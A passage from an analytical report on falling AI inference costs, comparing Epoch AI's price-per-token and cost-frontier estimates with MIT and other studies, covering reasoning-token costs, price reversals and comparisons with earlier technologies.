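Chatbot Arena provides a partial test of whether tuning to test questions explains the decline. It has no fixed answers for a model to memorise, although developers can still tune models to please voters. If tuning to test questions caused most of the decline, prices should have fallen much more slowly on Chatbot Arena. At the levels of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, they fell faster there than on any other benchmark. At GPT-4o's level, the rate was 178, compared with 715 to 870 on the other benchmarks, but much of this gap comes from differences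 in the end dates. By February 2025, the price of matching GPT-4o had fallen 42-fold on Chatbot Arena and 62-fold on the other three benchmarks. Tuning may have inflated the fastest rates, but it is unlikely to account for most of the decline.

Benchmark contamination can substantially distort the measured price trend even when it barely affects how models rank. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index from more than 21,000 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test material may have leaked into training data, left the ranking of models almost unchanged but shifted the measured price trend by 0.49 log points per year, a factor of about 1.6. This can happen because a price index depends on how far apart models are in measured quality, as well as on their order. Zhu's method and period differ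 from Epoch's, so the size of the shift does not carry over to Epoch's 2025 result, but Epoch's method is exposed to the same problem.

### How others quoted the range

The range became widely known through Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a summary of the Index's chapter on research, reported that prices had fallen "anywhere from 9 to 900 times per year", "depending on the task". It left out Epoch's caution about the fastest declines, and it attributed the spread to differences between tasks, although most of it comes from differences in performance level and date.

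The same summary highlighted a more than 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance on MMLU, from $20 to $0.07, in "approximately 18 months". The dates in Epoch's table, 30 November 2022 and 3 October 2024, are 22 months apart. Using 22 months instead of 18 lowers the annualised rate of decline from 43-fold to 22-fold.

Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* repeated the 18-month figure and said the cost of "high-end" models had fallen. The fall was in the price of a model scoring 64.8%, which is 21 points below GPT-4's score in March 2023. By October 2024, a model at that level was among the cheapest on the market.

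Gundlach and colleagues at MIT were more careful and correctly attributed the variation to performance level. Citing Epoch, they wrote that prices "may be" falling by 10 to 1,000 times per year "depending on the performance level", which rounds up both ends of Epoch's range.

Epoch later summarized the decline much more modestly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) omits the 900-fold figure and reports that the price per token at equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It predicts that AI will be very cheap if the trends hold up.

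## From price per token to cost per task

The rates so far are for the price of a token, but customers want answers. Models differ in how many tokens they use to produce an answer and in how often that answer is right, so a model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use.

### The cost of an attempt

One attempt at a task costs

cost per attempt = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

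For a reasoning model, the output tokens include the intermediate work, or thinking tokens, even when the customer cannot see them.

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both correctly answered a question about the odds of winning a lottery, using much the same method.

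| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Thinking tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Total output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini's output tokens cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.2's, but Gemini used 12 times as many, so its answer cost 2.6 times as much. The visible answers were almost the same length, and nearly all the extra cost came from thinking tokens.

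### The cost of a correct answer

Some attempts fail. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, a customer needs 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer, so

expected cost per correct answer = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that charges 1 cent per attempt and is right 20% of the time costs 5 cents per correct answer. A model that charges 3 cents and is right 90% of the time costs 3.3 cents. This calculation assumes the customer can recognise a correct answer at no cost, which is realistic for a program with automatic tests but much less so for legal advice.

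*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured both costs in July 2026 on the 30 questions of that year's AIME. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question five times and the other two models answered each once, all at their default reasoning settings.

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
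| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

All three models are right more than 90% of the time, so the success rate hardly affects the ranking. The averages don't show how much the last few correct answers cost. Using Fable instead of Terra for the whole test costs $5.78 more and yields two more correct answers, or $2.89 for each extra one. With so few questions, that difference could be chance.

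### Cost-of-pass and the human expert

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, used the cost of a correct answer to track progress. For a model m and a problem p, they define the cost-of-pass as

v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p)

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If the model never solves the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

The frontier cost-of-pass is the price of the cheapest option available for a problem, and one of the options is to hire a human expert:

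frontier(p) = min(lowest v among the models, expert's fee)

Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is almost always right. They estimate the expert's fee from typical pay and the time a problem takes. For AIME, the contest allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. They then average the frontier over all the problems in a benchmark. Including the expert keeps this average finite when a benchmark includes problems that no model solves.

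On hard tests, the expert's fee makes up most of the cost. For AIME 2024, the average cost per problem is $14.67 if the only options are GPT-4o mini and an expert, and $2.03 if they are o3-mini and an expert. These and the paper's other AIME figures fit an expert fee of $20 per problem. At that fee, paying an expert for 22 of the test's 30 problems would average $14.67 per problem across the test, and paying for three would average $2.00, which leaves about 3 cents for o3-mini's tokens. The frontier on AIME therefore falls mainly when a model solves a problem that previously needed a person, and cheaper tokens make little difference.

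Erol and colleagues tracked the frontier from May 2024 to February 2025 and fitted the curve

cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

where t is the time in months and c is a floor that the cost approaches but does not go below. The part above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. These halving times are equivalent to the declines of 24.5 and 3.23 times per year that later work cites.

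Both figures describe only the part of the cost above the floor, so the total cost falls more slowly. Suppose a problem costs $10 at first and the floor is $2. After a year at the MATH-500 rate, the $8 above the floor falls by a factor of 24.5, to 33 cents. The customer then pays $2.33, which is 4.3 times less than at first. The data also cover only nine months, so the annual rates are partly extrapolated.

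### Which models lowered the cost

To find out which kinds of model lowered the cost most, Erol and colleagues sorted their models into three groups: lightweight models costing less than $1 per million tokens, large general-purpose models, and reasoning models. They removed one group at a time and recalculated the frontier. The table shows how much the cost falls when each group is added to the other two and the expert.

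| Benchmark | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.4% | 0% | 33.0% |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | 75.3% | 44.7% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.7% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| MATH-500 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 81.0% |

Lightweight models drove the gains on easy arithmetic, where every model is accurate and so the cheapest one sets the frontier. Reasoning models drove the gains on hard mathematics. Without them, the frontier would be about four times as high on MATH-500 and five times as high on AIME. Large models made much difference only on knowledge-based tasks, which Erol and colleagues associate with them. Even there, lightweight models contributed more on BBQ, and reasoning models contributed more on GPQA Diamond.

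Spending more tokens on a model without built-in reasoning was rarely worthwhile. When Erol and colleagues had lightweight and large models answer each question three or four times and took the most common answer, the frontier did not fall on any benchmark. Asking a model to estimate a token budget and keep to it worked better, cutting the frontier by half on GPQA Diamond and by two thirds on GSM8K.

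### Epoch's check on evaluation costs

Epoch AI's price trends would overstate the savings if the cheapest models had become cheaper per token but used more tokens per task. Epoch AI checked six of the trends against the cost of running the whole benchmark and found similar declines. The two rates differed most at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the evaluation fell by a factor of 200 per year and the price per token by a factor of 400.

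Epoch's main table implies a rate of only about 250 for the price per token at that level. The check probably gives 400 because it used different data: it needed token counts, so it used Epoch's own benchmark runs, while most scores in the main table came from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Trends in LLM inference efficiency on downstream benchmarks*, the code for the analysis, also has a separate notebook and results folder for the check. As at GPT-4o's level, a small difference in scores could change the rate this much.

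The cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold per year, and the price per token fell 400-fold. These rates are close when expressed as halving times, at 1.6 and 1.4 months. If the same models set both trends, the number of tokens needed to run the benchmark doubled each year.

The check does not divide by the success rate. This matters little at a fixed performance level, because every model on the list scores at least as well as the first. Dividing by the success rate would usually make the decline faster. At GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the price per token fell 313-fold, while the score rose from 33% for GPT-4 to 53% for Phi 4. If both models used the same number of tokens, the cost per correct answer fell about 500-fold.

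The check supports Epoch's use of token prices for the models it included. But it covers only six trends, and none includes reasoning models, whose token use varies far more.

### When the model with cheaper tokens costs more

Chen and colleagues measured how often the model with the lower list price costs more to run. In the first version of their study, from March 2026, they ran eight models on nine benchmarks with a total of 11,872 questions, and compared every pair of models on each benchmark. They used the sum of a model's input and output prices as its list price. Reversals occurred in 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%.

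In the May 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues extended the study to 12 tasks, including agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a job. Reversals made up 32% of the 336 comparisons, a larger share than in the earlier version. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

The largest reversal was 28-fold. Running MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, cost $219 with Gemini 3 Flash and $8 with Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku's list price was 1.7 times as high. But Chen and colleagues ran Haiku with its extended thinking turned off, so this compares a model that reasons at length with one that hardly reasons. Among models using extended thinking, they highlight a 6.2-fold reversal between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark.

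Haiku also accounts for many of the other reversals. It is involved in 25 of the 55, according to a count based on the March cost table. Another 16 come from two pairs of models with nearly equal list prices: Gemini 3.1 Pro at $14.00 and GPT-5.2 at $15.75, and Gemini 3 Flash at $3.50 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $3.60. Without Haiku and those two pairs, 14 reversals remain in 171 comparisons, or 8%. List price is therefore usually a reliable guide to which reasoning model is cheaper to run if the difference is large, but of little use if it is small.

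The study also treats cost separately from quality. A model that costs more to run may answer more questions correctly, so some reversals could disappear if the comparison used cost per correct answer.

### Tracing the difference to thinking and turns

In the March version, Chen and colleagues set the cost of thinking tokens to zero and ranked the models again to test whether those tokens caused the reversals. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 model pairs. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they match exactly, rose from 0.563 to 0.873. Thinking token use varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash used 208.7 million across the nine benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 24.2 million.

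Setting one component to zero works less well when several factors interact, because the effect of each depends on the others. The May version instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect across those orders.

The lottery question can illustrate the method with two factors, price and number of output tokens. Moving from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash raises the cost by 2.3 cents. The two possible orders are:

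| Order of changes | Effect of price | Effect of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price first, then tokens | −1.1 cents | +3.4 cents |
| Tokens first, then price | −13.6 cents | +15.8 cents |
| Average (Shapley value) | −7.3 cents | +9.6 cents |

The averages add up to the actual difference of 2.3 cents, but the effect of either factor alone depends heavily on the order in which the factors are considered. With this method, Chen and colleagues traced the cost differences mainly to thinking tokens and the number of turns, or rounds of interaction between a model and its environment. One model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. According to Moon, thinking tokens explain the reversals on single-turn tasks, while turns and accumulated context also contribute on agentic tasks.

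An agent's turns are expensive because it typically sends its whole work history back to the model each time. If every turn adds d tokens to the history, k turns require d × k(k + 1)/2 input tokens. Ten turns take 55d and twenty take 210d, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes this quadratic growth and how shortening the history or caching can limit it. Caching cuts the price of repeated input to about a tenth. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agentic coding used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task, and that input tokens drove the cost even with caching.

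How spending divides between input and output depends on their prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down a coding agent's spending at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the spending, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the spending. At the price ratios implied by that breakdown, Epoch's blended price is about six times the agent's average cost per token.

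### The same question at different prices

Even for one model and one question, the cost varies between runs. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME questions. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini used 9.7 times as many thinking tokens in one run as in another. The average ratio between the longest and shortest runs was 2.6.

This random variation between runs makes the cost of a single question hard to predict, but it has much less effect on the cost of a whole benchmark. It therefore does not prevent measuring a trend in cost per task. The standard deviation for a single question was about 29% of its average cost. Over 60 questions of similar cost, independent variations would mostly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 4% in the total.

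A model's settings are harder to account for. Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting, with GPT-5.2 at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, so they ranked particular configurations of the models. In an earlier test on five questions, Moon found that GPT-5.4-mini cost four times as much per attempt at high effort as at low, and got four answers right at both settings. Five questions are too few to show that the extra effort was useless, but the test does show that changing the setting can quadruple the cost of an attempt at the same list price.

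### What the exclusion of reasoning models does to a trend

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash show why Epoch left reasoning models out. By Epoch's blended price, GPT-5.2 costs $4.81 per million tokens, more than four times Gemini 3 Flash's $1.13. But in the March study, running all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond cost more with Gemini ($11.28) than with GPT-5.2 ($9.15).

Differences in token use could also distort a long-term price trend. At GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the price per token fell 313-fold in 21 months. If the last model used 8.6 times as many tokens as the first, which is the ratio of Gemini 3 Flash's thinking tokens to Claude Opus 4.6's, the cost per task would have fallen only 36-fold, or 8-fold a year instead of 27-fold.

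Excluding reasoning models can also hide real savings. Erol and colleagues report that by February 2025, when Epoch's data end, these models were already the cheapest way to get correct answers to hard mathematics problems. A trend without them can miss a fall in cost that comes from solving more problems, even at a higher price per token. Epoch's 2025 rates are therefore most informative about tasks that models without extended reasoning could already do well. To include reasoning models, analysts would need to track the cost of reaching a given score, count every token and record the reasoning setting.

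## Epoch's 2026 remeasurement: 13 times cheaper per year

In September 2026 Epoch AI measured the decline again, this time pricing answers instead of tokens and including reasoning models. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 per year.

Epoch's page for the report lists only David Roodman as its author, but the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, credited "Emberson and Roodman" the following day. Luke Emberson, another Epoch researcher, may well be a co-author, because Epoch's pages can omit authors. The page for *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* lists only Tom Adamczewski, although Ben Cottier was the lead author.

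### From reasoning budgets to a lowest cost

A reasoning model's score and cost both depend on its reasoning budget, the amount of work the customer lets it do before answering. So Epoch draws a cost-performance curve for each model, which shows the score it reaches at each average cost per question. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* ("When thinking becomes as cheap as electricity", 2026).

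Suppose three invented models come out in the same year, and researchers run each at three reasoning budgets:

| Model | Released | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 50% for 1 cent | 65% for 4 cents | 75% for 20 cents |
| B | June | 55% for 0.5 cents | 70% for 2 cents | 80% for 5 cents |
| C | December | 60% for 0.1 cents | 66% for 0.3 cents | 76% for 6 cents |

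Each row gives three points on one model's curve. Joining the points gives estimated costs for the scores in between, but the example uses only the tested budgets.

The next step is to lay the curves over one another and keep the lowest cost at every score. Epoch calls the result the cost frontier. For a score s and a date t,

frontier(s, t) = lowest value of c(m, s) among all models m released by date t

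where c(m, s) is the cost per question at which model m reaches the score s.

In January, only A is available, so a score of 65% costs 4 cents and a score of 75% costs 20 cents. In June, B lowers these costs to 2 cents and 5 cents. In December, C lowers the cost of 65% to 0.3 cents, but the cost of 75% stays at 5 cents because reaching 75% with C costs 6 cents. Over the year, the lower score becomes 13 times cheaper and the higher one 4 times cheaper.

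The simplest way to turn these falling costs into a rate, which is the last step, is to compare the first and last costs. In the example, this gives falls of about 51% per quarter for the lower score and 31% for the higher one. Epoch's 47% is an average across many scores on five benchmarks. Huxiu describes it as a reasonable central value, since other models and ways of counting would give other figures.

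When the comparison uses curves, an advanced model run on a small budget can also count as a cheap way to reach an old level of performance, if it uses few enough tokens.

### The benchmarks and the changes from 2025

The five benchmarks cover science, mathematics and games of skill. Epoch's summary and the press coverage name three: GPQA Diamond (science), a set of chess puzzles, and FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics). The other two are probably a second mathematics test and a second game, because Roodman and Bye give a range of rates for each of those subjects.

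| | March 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Six, on general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and human preference | Five, on science, mathematics and games |
| Quantity priced | A million tokens, at a blended price | One question, at its average cost |
| Reasoning models | Excluded | Included |
| Data for each model | One score and one price | A curve of scores and costs |
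| Period | November 2021 to February 2025 | 2023 to mid-2026, with rougher evidence back to November 2021 |
| Decline per year | 9 to 900 times, median 50 | 13 times on average |

The new set includes no tests of programming, general knowledge or conversation, so its 13-fold average is not direct evidence about the cost of tasks such as writing software.

The scores may also be on a different scale. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the main GPQA Diamond series follows models that score at least 81.25%. This is an odd number to choose, but it has a simple explanation. A common adjustment rescales scores so that the 25% expected from guessing counts as zero:

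adjusted score = (raw score − 25%) / (100% − 25%)

If Epoch made this adjustment, the 75% score in its best-known example means answering 81.25% of the questions correctly.

Roodman and Bye sometimes describe the 13-fold rate as a trend of the past five years, but their main measurements cover only about three. For the earlier period, back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, they rely on what they call coarser evidence, and TechSpot notes that the earlier figures involve extrapolation. In the 2025 data, the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU fell 12-fold per year, which gives some support to the longer claim, although this is a price per token and the level of performance is very low.

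### Faster for new levels than for old ones

Epoch found that the rate depends on the subject and on how long ago a model first reached the level:

| | Fall per quarter | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| Any level when first reached | 66% | 75 |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

Roodman and Bye say that costs fall "half as fast" after two years. This is true of the quarterly percentage declines, but the factors by which costs fall per year differ sixteenfold.

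If the rate of price decline slows steadily (in logarithms) between the two published values, a new level of performance becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and 9 times cheaper in its second, or about 350 times cheaper over the two years. The rate falls to the average of 13 times per year when the level is about 15 months old. These figures depend on the assumed path, but they show why 13 would be a poor forecast for a level that a model reached last week, or for one that is already two years old.

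The average rate of decline also depends on the mix of levels a study tracks. It will be faster in a study that tracks many recent achievements than in one that tracks mostly old ones, even if both record the same prices.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The shape of the cost-performance curves may also contribute. The first model to reach a score often needs its largest reasoning budget, and the last few points can be very expensive. In the invented example, model A costs five times as much to run at 75% as at 65%. A slightly better model can reach the same score with a medium budget and avoid most of that expense.

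Not every benchmark follows the average pattern. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A buyer who expected the price of a new level to fall by two thirds in the first quarter would have been wrong for months. A steady percentage can summarise such a series, but it is little help in predicting when the next fall will come.

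### How much of the inequality comes from the task?

The annual factors range from 7 for the slowest game to 19 for the fastest mathematics test, less than a threefold spread. The 2025 factors ranged from 9 to 900, a hundredfold spread. The new range is narrower partly because the figures for mathematics and games average several levels, while each 2025 rate described one level on one benchmark.

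Averaging the 2025 rates for each benchmark makes the comparison fairer and shrinks the gap between the slowest and fastest price declines from a factor of 100 to about 13. Geometric means of rates recalculated from Epoch AI's table range from 16 times per year for MMLU to about 200 times per year for MATH level 5, though Epoch did not publish these figures itself. Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in the age of the performance levels.

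As in the 2025 table, how fast the price falls depends much more on how long ago a performance level was first reached than on the subject tested. In both sets of results, the declines are therefore better described as unequal over the life of a performance level than as unequal across tasks.

Differences between tasks compound over time. At 19 times per year, a cost falls about 6,900-fold in three years, and at 7 times per year it falls about 340-fold. Some of the difference between these rates could also come from age, if the mathematics levels in Epoch's data are newer on average than the levels for games.

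### The 725-fold example

Epoch's main example compares two OpenAI models at a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, and estimate that it could reach this score for an average of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004, which they describe as a 725-fold drop. (Dividing the rounded costs gives 750.)

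This 725-fold fall over 18 months is not typical. At Epoch's average rate of 13-fold per year, the cost would have fallen 47-fold in the same time. The actual fall is equivalent to about 81-fold per year, or 67% per quarter, which is close to the rate Epoch found for levels that models have only just reached.

The identity of the first model is also uncertain. The date fits o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January 2025, rather than the full o3, which followed on 16 April. But the cost fits o3 better. At o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents would buy about 68,000 tokens per question. That is nearly four times the average for Gemini 3 Flash, which itself used many tokens, in the March 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. At o3's launch price of $40 per million, 30 cents would buy a more plausible 7,500 tokens.

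If the model was o3, the fall took about 15 months instead of 18, and the annual rate of decline was nearly 200-fold instead of 81-fold. If it was o3-mini, the starting cost was probably below 30 cents, and the total fall was probably smaller than 725-fold. TechSpot and Tabarrok both repeat the name o3 with the January date.

Luna's price is also uncertain. OpenAI has cut it by 80%, and Roodman and Bye do not give the price per token behind their figure of $0.0004. If they used the reduced price, the same answers would have cost five times as much before the cut. If they used the original price, the answers now cost a fifth of that figure. The table below shows how this changes the result, with the 30 cents and the 18 months held fixed.

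| Assumption | Luna's cost per question | Total fall | Factor per year | Fall per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch used the reduced price; cost at the original price | $0.002 | 145-fold | 28 | 56% |
| Epoch's published figure | $0.0004 | 725-fold | 81 | 67% |
| Epoch used the original price; cost at the reduced price | $0.00008 | 3,625-fold | 236 | 74% |

A single price change by one company can thus change the decline in this example from 145-fold to 725-fold, or from 725-fold to more than 3,600-fold. Even the lowest of these is faster than 13 times per year. But the exact figure of 725 deserves little weight, as does Roodman and Bye's comparison to a $50,000 car selling for $69 a year and a half later.

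### DNA sequencing, computers, batteries and electricity

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI is falling faster than the prices of four earlier technologies: 4 times faster than DNA sequencing, 6 times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity.

"Six times faster" could mean that 13 is six times computing's annual factor. In that case, computing would have become more than twice as cheap every year. It could also mean that AI's rate is six times computing's on a logarithmic scale, so that AI's price halves in a sixth of the time. The second reading fits the historical data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a calculation by the economist William Nordhaus that computing performance improved by an average of 55% per year from 1940. The ratio of the logarithms is

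ln(13) / ln(1.55) = 2.56 / 0.44 = 5.9

or about 6. Batteries pass the same test. TechSpot reports that their cost fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which gives a ratio of 18.

The rates below follow from Epoch's ratios on this reading.

| Technology | Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | more than two decades | 47% | 13 months |
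| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity | the century to 1973 | 5% | 15 years |

Epoch compares about three years of AI prices with 61 years for computing and a century for electricity. Long averages include slow stretches, so a fairer test would compare AI with the fastest three years of each technology. TechSpot also points out that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, which leaves out decades of later development.

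Differences in age also complicate the comparison. The electricity series follows one product, the kilowatt-hour, for a century, while the AI average combines many levels of performance, each observed for a few years at most, so nobody yet knows how fast the price of a given level falls over decades. Costs fall fastest when a level is new. For a level that is two years old, the decline of 4.7 times per year is still faster than for the other technologies, but the lead over DNA sequencing shrinks from a ratio of 4 to about 2.4.

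Benchmark scores also differ from the units used for electricity and computing in that they do not add up. A kilowatt-hour was the same amount of energy in 1900 and 1970, and two of them do twice the work of one. Nordhaus measured computing in standard operations, a weighted mix of additions and multiplications, which buyers can also add up. But two answers from a model that scores 40% are not equivalent to one from a model that scores 80%, and a rise from 70% to 75% may take much more or much less ability than a rise from 30% to 35%.

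Epoch's method avoids part of this problem because it holds the score fixed, so there is no need to judge how much better 75% is than 70%. It still assumes that two models with the same score provide the same thing. Zhu found that training on test questions can make that assumption false and distort the price trend. Huxiu makes a similar point about units, and calls the "price of thought" a research programme more than a mature measure.

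The comparison also uses the lowest available cost for AI, while its figures for other technologies may be closer to what typical buyers paid. And AI companies may be selling below cost and covering the losses with investors' money, as one reader of Epoch's summary objected.

A price that halves every three months is falling unusually fast by any of these standards. The claim that no other transformative technology has matched this rate is less certain, because it depends on the periods and units chosen.

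### Benchmark questions and open-ended work

Most paid work lacks the clear instructions and known answers that benchmark questions have. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, posting as Mira, argued that the cost of reaching a benchmark score leaves out retries, the software around the model, and human review of the result. Mira expects the cost of finished, checkable work to fall much more slowly than 13 times per year.

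That is a prediction, but simple arithmetic supports it wherever people check the output. Suppose an answer costs 30 cents to generate and $5 of someone's time to verify. If the generation cost falls 725-fold, the total falls from $5.30 to just over $5, or by about 6%. To make the whole job much cheaper, a better model would also have to reduce the checking, for instance by making errors so rare that a quick look is enough.

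Huxiu describes a chain that runs from computing power through tokens, benchmark ability, completed tasks and verified tasks to business results. In its view, Epoch has moved the measurement from tokens to ability, but the economic effects depend mostly on the later steps. Huxiu also says Epoch accepts that benchmarks are not real work and that different abilities are not naturally comparable.

Roodman and Bye likewise call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and for how that cost compares with other technologies. They consider their figures "reasonably representative of reality" but not exact. Their evidence that the figures are representative is strongest for tasks that resemble the tests, with short questions and easily marked answers.

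For harder work, there may not yet be a price to track. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a cost frontier for that standard would have no models on it.

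## Why other estimates give different rates

Other researchers estimate that prices in the same market fall by anywhere from 7% to more than 98% a year. Most of this spread comes from differences in what they price and which models they count, and a smaller part comes from real disagreement about how fast AI is getting cheaper.

### The cost of running a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT calculated the cost of running three benchmarks in full: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of software engineering), and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's benchmarking data and multiplied it by the lowest price any host charged at the time. When a model's price changed, they added another entry for it. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models, and their smallest, for SWE-bench Verified,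 has 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark they fitted the regression

ln(cost of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

where t is the time in years and

logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost for models with the same score, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) per year. The logit stretches the score scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.21 to the logit, compared with 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%. Gundlach and colleagues chose the logit because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and because earlier research had found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as computing power increases.

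Their main results exclude every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a cost-conscious buyer would have little reason to choose it. The table gives the factor by which costs fell per year, with the number of prices in brackets.

| Benchmark | Cost-efficient models | 90% interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (53) | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 (135) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (42) | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 (109) |
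| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (13) | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 (21) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a fall of 5 to 10 times per year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes a factor of 1, which would mean no decline, so the summary depends mainly on the other two benchmarks. Including the less cost-efficient models lowers every rate. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also optimise models for qualities these benchmarks do not measure, such as speed.

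They also sorted the models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and followed the cheapest models in each. Costs fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band and only 1.7 in the lowest. This 18-fold difference within one benchmark is much larger than the difference between benchmarks, as in both of Epoch's analyses. The trend line fits poorly in the band from 40% to 60%, where costs dropped suddenly. That band includes GPT-4o's score of 53%, the performance level for which Epoch reported its 900-fold figure.

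### Why MIT found less than Epoch's 2025 analysis

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding slower declines than Epoch AI did in 2025. They accounted for the number of tokens used, and newer models, especially reasoning models, use more. Their data start in April 2024, so they leave out the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch.

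Counting tokens lowers the rate modestly for models without extended reasoning. In Epoch's own check, it at most halved the rate, from a factor of 400 per year to 200. It should matter more in the MIT data, which include reasoning models.

The argument about the early years fits Epoch's data badly, since Epoch's median rate rose from 50 to 200 when it removed prices from before January 2024. The end date of the MIT data probably matters more than the start date. Epoch's data stop in February 2025, just after cheap models caught up with GPT-4o, while the MIT data run for another nine months and so spread that sudden price drop over a longer period.

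A larger sample makes an estimate steadier, but not necessarily lower. The regression formula does not explain the lower rate either, because it gives a decline of about 100 times per year (90% interval roughly 20 to 500) when fitted to the prices per token of the 12 models in Epoch's four GPQA Diamond lists. This calculation uses Epoch's table and is neither group's own estimate. The difference must therefore come mostly from the data. Epoch lists those 12 models because each set a new lowest price at some level, whereas the MIT sample also includes many models that fall between Epoch's levels.

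Epoch moved towards the MIT range before its September 2026 remeasurement. In February 2026, its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* put the decline at "very roughly" 5 to 10 times per year. A footnote describes the 2025 analysis as less than ideal evidence because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and to developers' efforts to raise benchmark scores.

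### Three measures of one market

Economists who measure inflation usually want to know how prices have changed across a whole market, rather than what the cheapest adequate product costs.

A matched-model index compares each product's price with the price of the same product a month earlier. A new product has no earlier price, so it enters the comparison only in its second month. A hedonic index, which is one kind of quality-adjusted price, uses a regression to estimate how much buyers pay for quality, and then measures how prices change from month to month when quality stays the same.

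The two can give very different results. Suppose two models, P and Q, are on sale in January, and a third, R, is also on sale by December.

| Model | Ability | January price | December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| Q | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| R | 2 | – | $1 |

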